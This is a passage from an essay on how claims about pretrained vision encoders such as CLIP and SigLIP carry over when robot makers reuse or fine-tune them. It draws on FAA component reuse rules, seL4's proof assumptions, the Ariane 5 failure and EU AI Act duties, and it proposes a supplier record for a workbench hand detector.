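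The circular relies on DO-178B, a standard that sets objectives for developing and testing airborne software. For each objective, the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, what evidence it has, and what work remains for the integrator. If any work remains, the supplier can't get full credit, even if it has specified exactly what the integrator must do.

This practice would be useful for claims about encoders. A supplier that had tested a hand detector on workshop photographs might earn partial credit towards the claim "the detector signals every hand in this workshop", but none towards "the arm slows", because that depends on parts the supplier has never seen.

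The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a first product that contains it. A later product can then use the component without the FAA reviewing the supplier's data again, if the component is unchanged, the product stays within the letter's limits and no new concerns arise. The integrator must still validate the supplier's assumptions and run the tests that depend on the new aircraft, such as timing and memory checks. The letter states that accepting a component in one project does not approve it for use in another.

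If anyone changes the component, the letter no longer covers it. The companies involved must analyse the effects of the change and seek acceptance again as part of a project. An integrator that makes the change without the supplier's help becomes responsible for meeting the objectives that apply to the component. By this standard, a robot maker that fine-tunes an encoder would become responsible for showing that the encoder still works as claimed.

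In ordinary software, engineers can trace a changed line of code to the requirements and tests it affects. Fine-tuning can change all 400 million of SigLIP's weights at once, and nobody has identified which weights matter for recognizing hands, so the robot maker would have to compare the old and new encoders' outputs instead.

The FAA also requires suppliers to keep a list of everyone who buys or uses the component, and to agree with them on how to share reports of problems in service. The component may lose its reusable status everywhere if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, for one system containing it. That fits the stress tests, in which one weakness in CLIP affected several assistants. But if anyone can download an encoder, its supplier doesn't have a list of users.

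### A kernel with a proof and a list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. It has a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes, which is far more than anyone has proved about an encoder like SigLIP. Even so, the proof supports an argument about a whole system only under certain assumptions.

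seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. For example, the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) are right, and that another 1,200 lines have started the kernel properly. It also assumes that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. A builder who adds such a device must verify its driver, or the proof no longer carries over, although the kernel's own code hasn't changed.

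The builder also has to set the system up correctly. According to seL4, the guarantee that one program can't alter another's data fails if the builder gives the first program permission to write to that data. The secrecy guarantee doesn't cover timing, so a program might still get information from how long an operation takes.

The theorems also differ between versions. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists two circuit boards with the same processor architecture, ARMv7. For the Sabre Lite board, the proofs cover secrecy and the match between the C code and the machine code, among other properties. For the IMX8MM-EVK board, they show only that the C code matches its specification. A builder who moved from the first board to the second would still be using seL4 but would no longer have a proof of secrecy.

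Writing down the assumptions has proved useful in practice because it showed where to look for defects. The project reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since researchers completed the main proof in 2009. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

The supplier of an encoder can't fully copy this approach. seL4's developers can list every assumption because a formal proof makes its assumptions explicit. The results of testing an encoder on photographs may depend on anything those photographs have in common, including things nobody noticed and the supplier therefore can't list.

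### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, because of an assumption that had been true of Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry's account.

The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

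The alignment software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The computer treated this as a fault and shut down. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

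The engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three in range. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, where the trajectory kept it safely below the limit. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

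Of the four conditions, the domain condition failed first, because the new rocket produced values outside the software's safe range. The interface condition failed as a result, because the main computer was no longer reading the orientation data that the claim described. The identity condition held, so checking that the software was unchanged would only have given false reassurance. The use condition arguably held too, because the main computer steered by the numbers it received.

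Two routine measures could have prevented the loss. One was a statement of the limits on the system's use, which Lions says "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device". The other was a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned flight. The project team simulated the complete flight many times but used software models in place of the inertial reference systems, partly because it considered the real units already fully qualified.

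Afterwards, the European Space Agency promised to improve communication between equipment and system teams. Equipment teams would report how their units behave normally and when they fail, and system teams would tell them how the units would be used in flight (*Ariane 501*, 1996). When a robot maker simply downloads an encoder, the supplier never learns how it will be used.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

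The European Union's AI Act also divides duties between suppliers and builders. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and become part of many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that provides such a model must give builders documentation of the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, integration requirements and training data, and must keep it up to date.

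These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission planned to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the provider of CLIP, which was released in 2021, would still have several months to comply if the duties covered it at all.

The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models may not cover a shared pretrained encoder. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 output vectors, so they don't meet this test by themselves. The test is only indicative, and the Commission allows other models to qualify if they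 are general enough. A vision-language model generates text, so it could qualify if its training was large enough.

Even if an encoder qualified, a free and open-source licence could exempt its supplier from the duty to inform builders, unless the model posed what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption exists partly because published weights, architecture and usage information already make a model fairly transparent. Anyone can study an encoder whose weights are published, but the weights don't show a builder how it responds to gloved hands.

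A company that builds a general-purpose model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. If it also modifies the model, it may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

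A modifier that does reach it has to document only the modification, such as the new training data. Under the FAA's approach, a company that changes a component without the supplier's help takes responsibility for the whole component. The difference matters for fine-tuned encoders because descriptions of the original model and the extra training do not together provide evidence about the resulting model.

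The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also don't cover other EU laws, including those on liability.

### Why compute is a poor measure of change

The threshold of a third of the original training compute misses changes that matter for claims about a component. The fine-tuning in *Robust CLIP* used roughly 1/170 of that amount, yet it made one version of CLIP much worse at recognising satellite images. A study of the original CLIP on such images would be a poor guide to that version.

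Even a change that involves no training can break a contract. If an engineer halved every number in the encoder's output, a hand that used to score 5 would score 2.5, and an arm that slows at scores of 4 or more would no longer slow for that hand.

A modification can also cross the threshold without changing the encoder. Suppose a company freezes a vision-language model's encoder and trains the language model on a large amount of new text. The training could use more than one-third of the original compute, while the encoder still produced exactly the same vectors for every image. Findings about the encoder's output would remain valid, but the company would need to check again how the language model uses that output.

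The Commission's definition of "the same model" also differs from the identity condition. Under that definition, any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle. A supplier could therefore release new weights that invalidate every published finding about its encoder, and the encoder would still legally be the same model. If the documentation duties apply, the supplier has to update its documents, but builders would have to notice for themselves that the old findings no longer hold.

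The compute threshold may still be reasonable for the Commission's purpose, which is to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk without burdening everyone who fine-tunes a model. Compute is easy to estimate and may be a fair guide to such changes. But whether a claim about the encoder still holds after a modification depends on how much the modification changes the encoder's output on the inputs the claim covers.

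### What an encoder's supplier could provide

Engineers can learn from developers' papers whether an inherited encoder was trained further. The PaliGemma and OpenVLA papers, for example, both report further training, so findings about the original encoders need rechecking. But a description of the training doesn't establish a limit on how far any vector moved.

A supplier could do better with a record like the one below, which combines the practices above with the four conditions. The example entries describe the invented hand detector for the workbench robot. As before, the arm slows at a score of 4 or more.

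| Entry | Example | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact encoder | A hash of the weights file, plus the image resizing, colour scaling and number format | Confirms that the robot runs the studied version |
| Reference outputs | 100 images with their expected vectors | Looks for differences due to hardware or software |
| Layer and tokens | The average of the patch tokens after the final layer | Connects the detector to the same vectors |
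| Input set | Overhead views of workbenches in a stated range of light, with bare hands or listed types of glove | Compares it with the robot's workplace |
| Error bound | No score below 5 in 3,000 independent images of hands, giving 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% score below 5 | Decides whether this is good enough |
| Permitted changes | The encoder's output moves by at most 0.5 on every image of a hand in the input set | Measures the movement after any fine-tuning |
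| Retest triggers | New weights, camera, number format or type of glove, or any hand that scores below 4.5 in use | Repeats the affected tests |
| Known failures | Images of hands that the detector missed | Tries them on the whole robot |
| Left to the builder | Whether the arm slows when the score reaches 4 | Verifies the controller and brakes |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the weights changes the hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show whether two files match, but not how much they differ.

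The permitted change is 0.5, as in the earlier example of this detector, so a hand that scored at least 5 still scores at least 4. A frozen encoder passes automatically if the reference outputs match.

After fine-tuning, the builder could measure the movement on another 3,000 independent images of hands from the same distribution. If none moved by more than 0.5, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such images move that far. Together with the supplier's result, this would show a miss rate below 0.2% with at least 90% confidence. The builder would get a better bound by testing the fine-tuned detector on those images, because 3,000 successes would show a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Measuring the movement is worthwhile mainly when the record contains many claims about the same kind of image, because the builder can use one measurement for all of them.

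The error bound in the table is statistical because nobody can yet prove a useful bound for an encoder of this size. The bound doesn't show whether misses are isolated or consecutive, which makes a large difference to the arm. A better record would add results from continuous video, including the longest run of missed images.

Zheng and colleagues propose linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that after a change engineers redo only the affected work. In this record, a new type of glove would affect the input set and error bound but not the hash. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a shift in the system's inputs can invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's threshold, even if it doesn't immediately make the system unsafe. The trigger at 4.5 would prompt a retest while the arm still slows for the hand. The FAA uses similar margins for ordinary software. For example,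 it lists having less than 5% of memory left after a change as a possible safety concern.

Someone has to pay for the tests, and the FAA expects the first project that uses a component to bear extra costs. The supplier of a free encoder may have no such project. If the weights are open, a robot maker or an independent laboratory could write the record instead, since anyone can calculate the hash and run the tests. They could also publish each failure under the hash of the affected weights, so that builders could check their own version for known failures even though the supplier has no list of users.
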